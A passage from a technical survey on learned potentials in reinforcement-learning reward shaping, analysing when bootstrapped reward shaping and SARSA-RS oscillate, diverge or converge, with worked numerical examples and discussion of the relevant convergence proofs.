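and the update for B is the same with the letters swapped. For η = 0.1, the new value of A is 0.99V(B) − 0.1V(A). If both values are wrongly at 1, both fall to 0.89, so the error shrinks. If A is at 1 and B at −1, A moves to −1.09 and B to 1.09. Every further sweep flips the signs and makes the errors 9% larger, and after 50 sweeps they are 74 times their original size.

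The potential causes this by correcting the same error twice. A's value is too high, so the term −ηV(A) lowers it. B's value is too low, which also lowers A's value, and the potential makes that effect larger. Together, the two effects push A's value further below zero than it was above zero. This also happens when the errors aren't exact opposites. Errors of 1 and 0, for instance, consist of a shared error of 0.5 and an opposite error of ±0.5, and the opposite part grows.

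Opposite errors shrink only if γ(1 + η) + η is below 1, so η must be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or 0.053 when γ = 0.9. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that full updates converge when η is below the same limit.

Most agents use a learning rate well below 1, which changes the result. One sweep then multiplies opposite errors by

1 − α(1 + η)(1 + γ)

and equal errors by 1 − α(1 + η)(1 − γ).

| α | η | α(1 + η) | Opposite errors, per sweep | Equal errors, per sweep |
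|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −1.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 | −1.09 | 0.89 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, η = 2 is stable even though it is 38 times the limit for full updates, and both kinds of error shrink faster than without shaping. The values diverge only when η exceeds about 9.5. The second and last rows are identical because the results depend only on the product α(1 + η). With one action per state, BSRS is TD learning with a higher learning rate, and an unshaped agent with a learning rate of 1.1 would oscillate in the same way.

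The oscillation also depends on updating both states at once. An agent that walks back and forth updates one state at a time, using the latest value of the other. Starting again from errors of 1 and −1, with η = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the first update changes A's error to −1.09. The next update uses A's new value and changes B's error to −0.98. Both errors then have the same sign and start to shrink. In the long run, each round trip multiplies them by 0.77, compared with 0.81 without shaping.

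### The gridworld test

Adamczyk and colleagues tested full sweeps in a 7 × 7 gridworld with sparse rewards and γ = 0.8. They counted the sweeps until no entry changed by more than a millionth, and averaged the count over 20 random starting tables. The proven limit for this discount factor is η = 0.111. They report that the values diverge near the ends of the proven range, but that the range where the values converge seems to extend further on the positive side. The number of sweeps kept falling as η rose past the limit, and at about three times the limit it was roughly 20% lower than without shaping. The best η relative to the limit was similar in other environments and with other discount factors.

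They loosely compare the result to the "edge of stability", the observation that gradient descent on neural networks typically runs close to the point where it becomes unstable. But they say the connection is unclear, and they offer no firm explanation.

The algebra of the two-state loop suggests a simpler reason. At η = 0.333, opposite errors in such a loop would grow by a factor of 1.4 per sweep, but a good route to a goal contains no such loop. Each state's error on the route depends on the next state's error, but not the reverse, so these errors may grow for a few sweeps and then die out as long as η is below 1. Errors that all states share shrink by a factor of 0.733 per sweep, compared with 0.8 without shaping. Reducing them to a millionth takes 45 sweeps instead of 62, a saving of 27%. If these shared errors were the slowest to disappear in the gridworld, they would account for a saving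 of about the size that Adamczyk and colleagues measured.

The proven limit is therefore exact for some tasks and much lower than necessary for others. A task can become unstable just above the limit if its best policy keeps alternating between the same states, as in patrolling between two points.

### How errors grow or cancel

Estimates also contain errors unrelated to oscillation. Q-learning tends to overestimate because it takes the maximum of uncertain values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by 0.1, up or down with equal probability. The larger estimate is 0.1 in three cases out of four and −0.1 in the fourth, so the state's estimated value is 0.05 too high on average.

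This maximum enters the BSRS target more than once, because the target is r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − ηV(s). An error b in the next state alone changes the target by

γ(1 + η)b

and the same error in both states changes it by

(γ − η(1 − γ))b

For γ = 0.9, η = 2 and b = 0.05, the target is 0.135 too high if only the next state's estimate has the error, and 0.035 too high if both states' estimates share it. Without shaping, the target would be 0.045 too high in both cases. BSRS therefore triples the target's error in the first case and slightly reduces it in the second.

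If the value estimates are off by b in the current state and b' in the next, these errors add η(γb' − b) to the shaping reward. This term is itself a shaping reward whose potential is η times the error. The agent receives too much reward for entering an overestimated state and loses the excess on leaving, provided the error hasn't changed in the meantime. BSRS also corrects the preferred action's entry faster, so an overestimate in a state the agent visits often should not last long. Overestimates are more dangerous in states that appear mostly as next states, because the agent rarely acts from them and so rarely corrects their values.

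Such an error can change a decision. Suppose the agent can move to either of two states, worth 0.9 and 0.6 under the task reward. With η = 2, BSRS stores these values as 0.3 and 0.2. An error of 0.11 in the second raises it to 0.31, so the agent prefers the wrong state. An unshaped agent with the same error would compare 0.9 with 0.71 and choose correctly. BSRS therefore makes wrong choices more likely if a network's errors stay the same size as its values shrink, but not if the errors shrink in proportion.

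When every state has the same upward bias, shaping makes no difference in the end. Suppose taking the maximum adds m to the value of every state. The settled values then satisfy

(1 + η)V(s) = m + r + γ(1 + η)V(s')

so the implied value, (1 + η)V(s), is too high by m/(1 − γ) whatever η is. For m = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.5 with or without shaping. BSRS doesn't cure Q-learning's general overestimation. It mainly changes how strongly uneven errors affect the agent while it learns.

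### Exploration before the first reward

If all values start at zero and the only reward is at the goal, the BSRS potential is flat until the agent finds the goal. With a different starting value, the agent receives a shaping reward from the first step, but this reward contains no information about the task. If every entry starts at q, each unrewarded step earns a shaping reward of −η(1 − γ)q. With q = 1, γ = 0.9, η = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, trying an action lowers its value to 0.97, compared with 0.99 without shaping, so the agent turns to actions it has not tried. With q = −1, trying an action raises its value to −0.97, so the agent repeats the first action it tried. Both tendencies exist without shaping, but shaping strengthens them.

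The agent's initial Q-values affect learning even when the potential is perfect. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent the optimal value function, V∗, as its potential in a 25 × 25 gridworld. When all Q-values started at −1 or at 1, the agent did not learn the route within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, because it couldn't distinguish untried actions from the best ones it had found. They report the best result with an initial value of 0.01. However, they explain that initial values should be slightly pessimistic, which would fit −0.01 better, since the best actions are worth exactly 0 under this potential.

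If every action's value starts at q, an action's value rises after the first try only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)q. To make good moves meet this condition and bad ones fail it, the designer can add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which changes the reward of each ordinary step by the same amount. If an ordinary step has a task reward of r, its reward should change by (1 − γ)q − r. In a gridworld with a reward only at the goal, agents with this shift reached the optimal policy, and agents with the other shifts tested did not within 250,000 steps.

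The shift causes a problem at the end of an episode, where the potential must remain zero. With a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and values starting at zero, the correct shift adds 1 to the reward on every ordinary step and 20 on the last one. The agent gets this 20 however the episode ends, even if it runs out of time. In some of the five training runs, the agent learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit keeps the return exact, but here it created a trap for an agent using one-step updates.

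*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* handles the time limit differently, keeping the ordinary potential when an episode times out, so the last step before a timeout brings no special bonus. Adding a constant c to the potential lowers the shaping sum by c if the agent reaches the goal or dies, and by c(1 − γᵀ) if it runs out of time after T steps. With γ = 0.99 and the paper's limit of 324 steps, these two reductions differ by only 4% of c.

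BSRS produces a similar shift by itself. In a long task with the same reward r on every step, the values settle near r/((1 − γ)(1 + η)), and the shaping reward on each step is then −ηr/(1 + η). With η = 2, this cancels two thirds of the constant reward. Müller and Kudenko's experiments with DQN suggest that this is the right direction for the shift. In Mountain Car, where the reward is −1 per step, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and did better with 1. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for a reward of 1 per step, it did better using potentials with zero or negative shifts than without shaping, and almost never succeeded with positive shifts. However, BSRS provides its shift only once the values have grown, while Müller and Kudenko's analysis concerns the first updates.

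A neural network's potential varies between states even before training. Müller and Kudenko found that untrained DQNs usually gave values between −1 and 1. If one state has a value of 0.5 and the next 0.6, BSRS with η = 2 and γ = 0.99 gives a shaping reward of 0.19 for moving from the first to the second, although neither value is based on experience yet.

### Exploration after the first reward

Once the agent has found a reward, the states on its route have positive potentials, while unexplored states still have potentials of zero. Suppose γ = 0.9 and η = 2, and the agent stands at a junction on a route it has fully learned. The junction has a value of 0.9, which BSRS stores as 0.3. Going through an untried door gives a shaping reward of −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value of going through the door falls from 0 to −0.06 on the first try and approaches −0.6 if the agent keeps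 finding no reward behind it.

The shaped agent has the same bias towards the known route as an unshaped agent, since the known route ends up 0.9 ahead of the door in both cases. If both agents are ε-greedy, they also try the door equally often, because their random moves don't depend on the size of the difference.

BSRS does change how quickly the preference spreads. When the agent steps back onto the route from an unexplored state, the entry for that step rises from 0 to 0.081 with or without shaping. With BSRS, this is 27% of the value stored for the state on the route, compared with 9% for an unshaped agent. The agent therefore learns sooner to return to the known route from the surrounding states. This helps if the route is good and there is nothing better nearby, but it delays the discovery of a shortcut that takes several unrewarded steps to find.

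A coarse potential can have a stronger effect because updating it also raises the potential of squares the agent has never visited. If the known route passes through one corner of a cell, the whole cell becomes attractive, while a better route through the next cell gets no credit until the agent has used it.

Müller and Kudenko also warn that when the potential changes later, the Q-values have already partly adapted to the old potential and may be too high or too low for the agent to benefit from the new one. Resetting the Q-values would throw away experience, and Müller and Kudenko leave the problem to future work.

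### Values that depend on behaviour

SARSA-RS doesn't have BSRS's direct loop, because it learns its coarse values from the filtered task reward, without the shaping rewards. But these values reflect what happened when the agent moved through each cell, and shaping changes how it moves. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that agents with different potentials converge to the same optimal policy but behave differently before they converge. A potential learned from the agent's behaviour therefore depends partly on its own earlier versions.

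Suppose two rooms both lead to an exit that gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99. The shortest path to the exit takes 10 steps through the left room and 6 through the right. An unpractised agent needs about 30 steps in either, so both rooms start with a coarse value near 0.74. The agent first finds the exit through the left room. The potential then leads it back there, it learns to cross the room in 10 steps, and the left room's value rises to 0.904. The right room's value stays near 0.74 because the agent has hardly been there since.

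Entering the left room now earns 0.16 more shaping reward than entering the right one, although the right room would be worth 0.037 more to an agent that knew its way around. Both coarse values are accurate for the agent's current behaviour, but it is a mistake to use them as a guide to the best behaviour. Occasional random visits to the right room will eventually improve the agent's route there and raise the room's coarse value, but the shaping makes those visits rarer.

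Underestimates also last longer than overestimates. If a room's value is too high, the agent goes there, finds less than it expected and lowers the value, but if the value is too low, the agent stays away and cannot correct it. This is a practical reason to start coarse values a little too high, as R-max does with unknown actions. However, the filter and the initial values of zero in SARSA-RS make the values too low when unfinished routes lead to unrecorded value.

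Even when the agent has learned a room's value well, that value can mislead it after a change of route. Suppose the agent used to enter by a door 8 steps from the exit, which gave the room a value of 0.923. The shaping then leads it to another door only 3 steps from the exit, and the room's value rises to 0.97. The old door's potential rises with the rest of the room's, although that door is still 8 steps from the exit.

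BSRS is less exposed to this because its maximum estimates the value of the best available action rather than the average result of the agent's behaviour. However, that behaviour still determines which entries the agent updates. Bahrpeyma makes it a separate safety requirement that the source of a potential stay accurate in the states the changing policy visits.

### Revisions that spread through a network

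An update to a neural network affects many states at once, so the potential can change in states where the agent has learned nothing new. Müller and Kudenko note that a network's values for unvisited states can change at any time during training. With BSRS, every such change also alters the shaping rewards in those states.

This feedback can make the estimates grow without limit, even in a network with a single weight w. Suppose the network gives state s the value w and the next state s' the value 2w. There are no rewards, so the correct weight is zero. The agent keeps training on the move from s to s'. With γ = 0.9, the target for s is 1.8w, which is higher than its current value, and raising w raises the target by even more. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so it doubles in about 9 updates.

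With η = 2, BSRS multiplies w by 1.24 per update, so w doubles in just over 3 updates. Each change in w is 1 + η times as large as it would be without BSRS, but in the same direction. For positive η, BSRS therefore accelerates this kind of divergence in TD learning but doesn't create it. Training on moves out of s' as well would help bring w down again, which is why the choice of training data matters.

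DQN reduces such problems by taking its targets from a target network that lags behind the online network, the one being trained. This gives the online network time to approach the targets before they change again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a compromise between targets that change on every step, which can make learning unstable, and targets that never change, which would stop progress. One drawback is that the target network contains older information. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to limit this drawback by prioritizing updates on which the two networks agree.

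Training can still be unstable with a target network. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if the online network fits its targets completely before each refresh, training becomes a series of full updates, with the same solution and the same risk of divergence. In the one-weight example, w would then grow by a factor of 1.8 at each refresh.

### Online or target network for the potential

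Bahrpeyma suggests two safeguards for potentials that come from value estimates. The agent can compute the potential from the target network, and it can update the potential less often than its value estimates. Bahrpeyma calls these design suggestions rather than established solutions.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested the first with BSRS and expected it to help, but computing the potential from the online network worked much better. In the settings they examined, shaping helped only with the online network. They call the result counterintuitive and don't explain it.

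The two-state loop suggests an explanation. Suppose the target network always supplies the ordinary next-state value, and either network can supply the potential. The agent trains the online network until it fits its targets, then copies it to the target network. The table gives the factor by which each refresh multiplies an error, for γ = 0.9 and η = 2.

| Source of the potential | Equal errors | Opposite errors |
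|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Online network | 0.75 | −0.19 |
| Target network | 0.7 | −4.7 |

When the potential comes from the online network, it adjusts as the values change. If A's value is too high, the term −ηV(A) lowers it, and the correction weakens as the value falls. A potential from the target network keeps the correction at its original strength until the next refresh. The value therefore far overshoots the right level, even though the same delay steadies an ordinary target.

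In practice the online network doesn't fit its targets completely. In the Atari experiments, the agent refreshed the target network every 1,000 steps and trained every fourth step, so it made about 250 updates between refreshes. With γ = 0.99 and η = 2, opposite errors grow if the online network closes more than about a third of the gap to its targets in that time, and shrink if it closes less.

If overshooting explains the result, a target network that changes gradually might work. Some agents replace the periodic copy with a running average, in which each update moves the target network's weights a small fraction τ of the way towards the online network's. Even if the online network fits its targets fully at every update, opposite errors are then multiplied by 1 − τ(1 + η)(1 + γ). With τ = 0.005, γ = 0.99 and η = 2, this factor is about 0.97, so the errors shrink. Comparing periodic copies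 with running averages, at several refresh intervals, would test whether overshooting is the cause.

The second safeguard, slower revision, can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the agent keeps the potential fixed until it has learned the shaped task completely, then sets it to η times its new values. Each stretch of learning ends with

V = V₀ − Φ

because a fixed potential lowers every value by that amount. Take a state worth 1 under the task reward, with η = 2 and all values initially at zero. After the first stretch, its value is 1. The potential becomes 2, so the next stretch ends with a value of −1. The potential then becomes −2 and the value 3, followed by −5, and so on without limit.

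At the end of each stretch the agent still ranks its actions correctly, since a fixed potential never changes that ranking. But after every revision it has to unlearn a larger error, and a network would soon have to represent very large values. With η = 0.5, the values would be 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, approaching the correct 0.667. With η = 2, the sequence settles only if the agent revises the potential before closing two thirds of the gap between its current estimate and the value it would learn under the current potential. BSRS with a large η therefore needs frequent revisions, in small steps.

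Bahrpeyma's safeguards suit potentials computed from estimates learned from the task reward alone, such as those in a coarse table or an abstract model. Shaping rewards never enter these estimates, so a delay makes the potential out of date but can't cause this overshooting. An agent could give BSRS the same protection by training a second value function on the task reward alone and using it for the potential, but BSRS would lose the simplicity that makes it attractive.

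Reward normalisation can add another feedback loop. Many agents divide their rewards by a running measure of the rewards' spread. If growing value estimates make the shaping rewards larger, the agent also divides the task reward by a larger number, which shrinks the values it is learning. Bahrpeyma advises monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately and, where the size of the shaping matters, normalising them separately.

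He also recommends experiments in which the agent stops updating its potential partway through training. If the agent then learns just as well, the continued feedback was not what helped it. For BSRS, the comparison would have to account for the change in scale, because freezing the potential makes the values move towards V₀ − Φ even when the agent has nothing left to learn about the task.

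## What the convergence arguments prove

A proof about shaping with a learned potential can establish three separate claims: that the optimal policies stay the same, that the agent's values converge, or that they converge sooner than without shaping. For example, potentials that rise in the wrong direction along the corridor don't change the optimal policy, but they do slow the agent down. Hounwanou and colleagues treat speed as a separate question, but they use the policy-invariance theorem to answer whether an agent converges to the right policy. The theorem identifies the right policy but doesn't show that PPO, the algorithm they train with, reaches it.

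### Optimal policies that stay the same

The cancellation argument that Devlin and Kudenko used for changing potentials assumes that the agent pairs the potentials chronologically, that the potentials are bounded, that the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, and that it doesn't depend on the action. Under these assumptions, the shaping rewards sum to −Φ₀(s₀) on every trajectory, so shaping doesn't change how policies rank.

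Not every method with a learned potential meets these premises. SARSA-RS and BSRS compute both terms of each shaping reward from the same version of the potential. The tile-coding variant of SARSA-RS takes the two terms from successive versions, but it drops the shaping reward on the last move. BSRS also needs a proof that its potential stays bounded, because the potential is a multiple of values that may diverge.

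Slow divergence would not by itself break the cancellation. In the two-state loop with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, opposite errors grow by 9% per sweep. If the agent made one sweep per step and paired the potentials chronologically, the size of the leftover term γⁿΦₙ(sₙ) would be multiplied by 0.9 × 1.09 = 0.981 at each step. The term would still vanish, so policies would keep their order even as the values grew without limit. With η = 0.2 the factor is 1.152, so the leftover term grows and the policies may no longer keep their order.

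Bahrpeyma raises a more basic objection about what the potential depends on. If it depends only on time, adding a clock to the state gives an ordinary MDP, to which the theorem applies. The same works for a summary such as a belief or a set of visit counts, provided the summary's next value depends only on its current value and the agent's next move. But a potential computed from the agent's value table, replay buffer or policy would require adding all of these to the state. Bahrpeyma argues that a theorem about that enormous, changing process does not apply to the original task, where invariance "does not follow and should not be claimed".

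The objection is right about convergence but seems too strong about invariance. The terms cancel on each trajectory however the potentials were produced, so under the four premises a policy's expected shaped return is still its task return minus Φ₀(s₀). This holds even if the policy's actions influence later potentials. A policy optimal for the task therefore remains optimal with shaping.

When the agent updates the potential from its own experience, the shaped reward for the same step from s to s' can change over time, depending on what the agent has learned so far. The standard convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes that each action in each state has a fixed distribution of rewards, so it can't be applied directly. Bahrpeyma's comparison of methods lists exact preservation of the optimal policies as the typical guarantee for potentials derived from values, but he adds that such an entry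 describes the construction and not any particular deep-learning system built on it.

His survey also contains a reply for methods that use one version of the potential per update. Each update belongs to a problem with a fixed potential, which the 1999 theorem covers, just as it does when replayed rewards are recomputed under the current potential. BSRS is one such method, since Adamczyk and colleagues hold the potential fixed between training updates.

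But an agent that takes one step towards the solution of each problem may not reach any of them. In the simplest case, again the two-state loop, every potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, yet the agent's values swing further apart. If the agent had to choose which of the two states to enter, it would eventually change its preference on every sweep. The reply therefore shows that each version of the potential preserves the optimal policy, but it doesn't settle whether the agent's values converge.

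### A potential that settles

Convergence follows if the potential itself converges. Suppose it approaches a limit Φ∞, and write d(s) for its current distance from that limit, Φ(s) − Φ∞(s). Define

W(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ∞(s)

which is the implied value with the final potential in place of the current one. Substituting this into the shaped Q-learning update gives

W(s,a) ← W(s,a) + α[r + e + γ maxₐ' W(s',a') − W(s,a)], with e = γd(s') − d(s)

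This is ordinary Q-learning on the task reward, apart from the error e. If no potential is further than δ from its limit, e is at most (1 + γ)δ in either direction. Q-learning with rewards that are wrong by at most that amount ends up with values that are wrong by at most

(1 + γ)δ/(1 − γ)

As the potential converges, δ goes to zero, and so does this bound. W therefore approaches Q₀, the optimal action values under the task reward, and Q approaches Q₀ − Φ∞. Convergence also requires the usual Q-learning conditions, including learning rates that sum to infinity but whose squares have a finite sum.

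This argument, unlike the cancellation argument, works with either pairing. With chronological pairing, the arrival term uses a slightly later version of the potential, which also converges to the limit. Same-version pairing adds a leftover to the return, but this doesn't prevent convergence because the leftover stops growing once the potential has settled.

The agent can choose correctly before the potential settles completely. In the second cell of the corridor, with γ = 0.9, forward is better than back by 0.171. If every potential stays within δ of its limit, the error in each action's value is at most 19δ, so the order is safe once δ is below 0.0045. This threshold assumes the worst case, in which the errors always push the two actions' values in opposite directions. In Devlin and Kudenko's maze, the potentials never settled, but their fluctuations averaged out.

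Bahrpeyma describes a related 2025 theorem by Lidayan and colleagues. If a potential is bounded and only increases during training, the shaped policy's task return eventually stays arbitrarily close to the optimum. The result holds because a bounded potential that only increases must converge. Learned potentials often rise at first but can fall when the agent corrects an overestimate, so few are certain to meet the theorem's conditions.

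A potential that the agent computes once and then keeps fixed, as in Marthi's method, meets the premise that the potential converges as soon as the agent starts using it. For BSRS the argument is circular, because the potential converges only if the values do. A tabular BSRS agent that meets the convergence conditions for Q-learning may still fail to converge, but if it does converge, it can't converge to a wrong policy.

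### Does the coarse table of SARSA-RS settle?

In SARSA-RS the potential is a table of cell values, which the agent learns from the filtered task reward. Except in badly designed cases, these values would converge if the agent kept to one fixed policy and lowered the learning rate suitably. But the policy depends on Q, which depends on the shaping rewards, which depend on the cell values. Grześ and Kudenko support the method with experiments and give no convergence proof. Both learning rates stayed at 0.1 in those experiments, so neither Q nor the cell values would ever have settled exactly.

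Two-timescale stochastic approximation can sometimes separate two quantities that depend on each other. One quantity's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the other's, so a proof can treat the slow quantity as approximately constant while analyzing the fast one, then treat the fast quantity as approximately settled while analyzing the slow one.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, used this approach for a potential learned alongside Q from an adviser's rewards. They made the potential learn faster than Q by requiring the ratio of Q's learning rate to the potential's to go to zero. Behboudian and colleagues later refuted the claim that this method leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that claim is separate from the convergence argument.

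Harutyunyan and colleagues' convergence proof also has gaps. They left out the details and referred to a similar proof for another algorithm. Theorems of this type normally require each table's average update to change smoothly with the other table, but their agent chose actions by an ε-greedy rule, under which the policy jumps whenever a different action becomes the highest-valued. A softmax rule would avoid these jumps.

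The learning rates in the experiments don't fit the theorem either. Q's rate started at 0.05 and was multiplied by 0.999 each time, so the rates sum to at most 50, however long training lasts. The ratio of the two learning rates goes to zero as required, but the standard conditions also require an infinite sum, because otherwise Q may stop changing before it reaches the correct values.

For SARSA-RS, the argument is simpler in the opposite order, where the coarse table learns more slowly than the ground table and the ground table uses Q-learning. The filtered rewards are bounded in absolute value by some R, so cell values that start at zero never exceed R/(1 − γ) in absolute value. One update therefore changes a potential by at most 2αᵥR/(1 − γ), where αᵥ is the learning rate of the coarse table.

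If each update uses a single version of the potential, revising the potential only shifts the implied value U(s,a), and everything else is ordinary Q-learning. If αᵥ becomes negligible compared with α, these shifts become negligible compared with Q-learning's corrections. U then converges to Q₀ even if the potential never settles, provided the agent updates every entry regularly. Once the agent ranks its actions correctly, its behaviour stops changing if ε is fixed and there are no ties. The coarse table can then settle too, because the policy it evaluates is fixed.

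The condition requires the potential to change slowly only in the long run, so the potential can still help speed up early learning. For example, with rates of 0.5/n for the coarse table and 0.1/n^0.7 for the ground table at the nth update, the coarse table has the higher rate for the first 213 updates. The argument doesn't carry over directly to the published algorithm, which uses SARSA at the ground level. SARSA's target also depends on the agent's exploration, which has to fade before the values can reach Q₀.

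### The contraction proof for BSRS

Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence for BSRS without assuming that the potential settles. They consider a full update, which replaces every entry by its exact expected target:

Q(s,a) ← r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − ηV(s)

Here and below, r and V(s') stand for averages over the possible outcomes. The proof shows that this update is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two tables multiplies the distance between them by at most a fixed factor below 1.

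Take two tables whose entries differ by at most D. The largest entries in any one state then also differ by at most D. The term −ηV(s) can therefore differ by at most |η|D between the two tables, and the term γ(1 + η)V(s') by at most γ|1 + η|D. The rewards are the same and drop out. After the update, the tables differ by at most

(|η| + γ|1 + η|)D

so the update is a contraction if

|η| + γ|1 + η| < 1

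For positive η, the left side is γ + η(1 + γ), which is below 1 as long as η is below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For η between −1 and 0, it is γ + |η|(1 − γ), which is always below 1. At η = −1 the next state's value vanishes from the target, so the agent can no longer carry reward backwards. The proven range is therefore

−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and its repeated application converges to that point from any starting table. Here, the fixed point has V = V₀/(1 + η).

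The upper limit on η is very low when the agent looks far ahead. For γ = 0.99, the discount factor in the Atari experiments, it is 0.005. The best η in those experiments, around 2, is about 400 times the limit, and the smallest positive value tested, 0.5, is about 100 times. At η = 2, the proof shows only that the distance between two tables grows by at most a factor of 4.97 per sweep. A better proof for full updates couldn't raise the limit for every task, because the two-state loop diverges just above it.

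Adamczyk and colleagues add that each state could have its own η, and that the proof carries over by simple substitution. Convergence still holds, but the proof needs a small change. Suppose γ = 0.9, state A has η = −0.9, state B has η = 0.05, and A leads to B. Both values of η lie in the proven range. If one value table is 1 higher than another in every state, their new values for A differ by 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.05 = 1.845, so the distance grows. Multiplying the difference in each state by 1 + η(s) before comparing fixes the proof. Measured this way, the distance shrinks on every sweep as long as each η(s) is in the range, and the values settle at V₀(s)/(1 + η(s)).

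### Larger shape scales through advantage learning

Most agents move each entry only part of the way towards its target. With a learning rate of α, the exact update becomes

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − ηV(s)]

Averaging with the old table doesn't extend the range of η that the contraction proof covers. The factor becomes 1 − α + α(|η| + γ|1 + η|), which is below 1 for the same values of η. But the bound is crude, because it always adds the errors in the old entry and the term −αηV(s). For the preferred action, these are the same entry with opposite signs, so their errors partly cancel.

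BSRS is advantage learning with a rescaled reward and a learning rate of α(1 + η). If α is chosen so that this product is 1, each entry moves all the way to its target:

Q(s,a) ← r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − c[V(s) − Q(s,a)]

For every η ≥ 0, the coefficient c = η/(1 + η) lies between 0 and 1, the range that the theorem of Bellemare and colleagues covers.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that advantage learning is optimality-preserving. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) explains this as meaning that at least one optimal action remains optimal and all suboptimal actions remain suboptimal. Bellemare and colleagues stress that an update can have this property without being a contraction. For BSRS, their theorem means that exact updates converge at a learning rate of 1/3 when η = 2, and at a learning rate of 1/11 when η = 10.

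Smaller learning rates are safe as well, although the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Write β = α(1 + η), suppose that β is at most 1 and η isn't negative, and let

D(s,a) = r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − Q(s,a)

be the distance from an entry up to its ordinary target for the rescaled reward. A negative D means that the entry is too high compared with its target. Each sweep adds βD(s,a) − βc[V(s) − Q(s,a)] to the entry. The proof then takes three steps.

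1. Let −M be the most negative D in the table. The update removes a share β of each entry's excess. The value of the next state may fall in the same sweep, but by at most βM, which lowers the target by at most γβM. The extra term of advantage learning only lowers entries and so can't increase the excess. After the sweep, M is at most 1 − β(1 − γ) times its old size.
2. No state value falls by more than βM in a sweep. Since M shrinks by at least a fixed factor, all these falls together add up to at most M/(1 − γ), counted from the start. The values are also bounded from above. A bounded quantity with a limited total fall can't keep rising and falling forever, so every V(s) converges.
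3. Once the state values have settled, each sweep multiplies the old entry by 1 − α and adds a constant, so the entries settle too. The only values they can settle at are those of the BSRS fixed point.

Stability therefore depends on the product α(1 + η), not on η alone. The table shows the largest η for which exact updates are proven to converge when γ = 0.99.

| Learning rate | Largest η | Argument |
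|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just below 0.005 | Contraction |
| 1/3 | 2 | Advantage learning |
| 0.1 | 9 | The three steps above |
| 0.01 | 99 | The three steps above |

The proven limit can be raised very little, because in the two-state loop the values diverge as soon as α(1 + η) exceeds 2/(1 + γ), which is 1.005 here. Neither argument covers the gridworld of Adamczyk and colleagues, where the values converged with full updates well beyond the proven limit.

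### From exact sweeps to learning agents

All these proofs assume that the agent knows the average outcome of every action and updates the whole table at once, whereas a Q-learning agent sees one random outcome at a time and updates one entry. Within the contraction range, its table still converges to the same values. The standard proof for Q-learning applies because the agent can read V(s) from its table and a sampled next state gives the right target on average.

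For larger η, the proof doesn't cover sampled updates. The first of its three steps requires every entry to close the same share of the distance to its target on each sweep, but an ε-greedy agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 tries its preferred action 37 times as often as each of the others. The target of a rarely updated entry may then fall faster than the entry can follow, so the excess can grow for a while instead of shrinking. BSRS may still converge in such cases. With equal update frequencies and a decreasing learning rate, a proof for sampled updates looks feasible, because α(1 + η) eventually drops below 1 for any fixed η.

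A replay buffer changes how often the agent updates each entry, and a small buffer may drop some actions. If the agent learns a table and uses one version of the potential in each update, this is no worse than the gap that sampling leaves, as long as every action keeps returning to the buffer.

With a neural network, the premises fail because an update to one state also changes the values of others. The Atari agents' learning rate of 0.0001 is far below 1/3, but it scales changes to the network's weights rather than setting the share of an error that one update removes. The tabular proofs therefore show neither that η = 2 is safe for a network nor that η = 10 is unsafe. Bahrpeyma makes the same point about all value-derived potentials, whose feedback loop has been analysed only in the tabular case.

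### Proofs of faster learning

The contraction proof does not support the claim that BSRS learns faster. The contraction factor is smallest at η = 0, where it equals γ, and rises as η moves away from zero in either direction. For γ = 0.9, the proof guarantees that an unshaped agent's errors shrink to a millionth of their initial size within about 131 full sweeps. At η = 0.05 the factor is 0.995, and the same guarantee takes about 2,760 sweeps. The gridworld agents learned faster as η grew, so the guarantee describes a worst case that did not occur in those experiments.

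The argument from advantage learning proves faster convergence only for values that are too high. With exact updates, each sweep multiplies overestimates by at most 1 − α(1 + η)(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and η = 2, halving them takes at most 231 sweeps, compared with 693 without shaping. An unshaped agent with a learning rate of 0.3 has the same guarantee. The argument gives no rate for values that are too low, and these make up almost all of a table that starts at zero in a task with a single distant reward.

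Bahrpeyma found only partial results on whether shaping helps. In one, from 2003, Laud and DeJong defined the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. They showed that when this horizon is short, learning time is polynomial in the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task. In another, from 2022, Gupta and colleagues proved that certain shaping rewards reduce the experience needed by an agent that explores by seeking novelty.

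In the corridor of 100 squares, a coarse table with cells of ten shortens the reward horizon to at most ten steps once it has settled. BSRS can't do this until the agent has learned the ordinary values. But a proof that the coarse table speeds up learning would also have to count the experience used to fill it, and neither of the two results, as Bahrpeyma describes them, counts that experience for a potential the agent is still learning.

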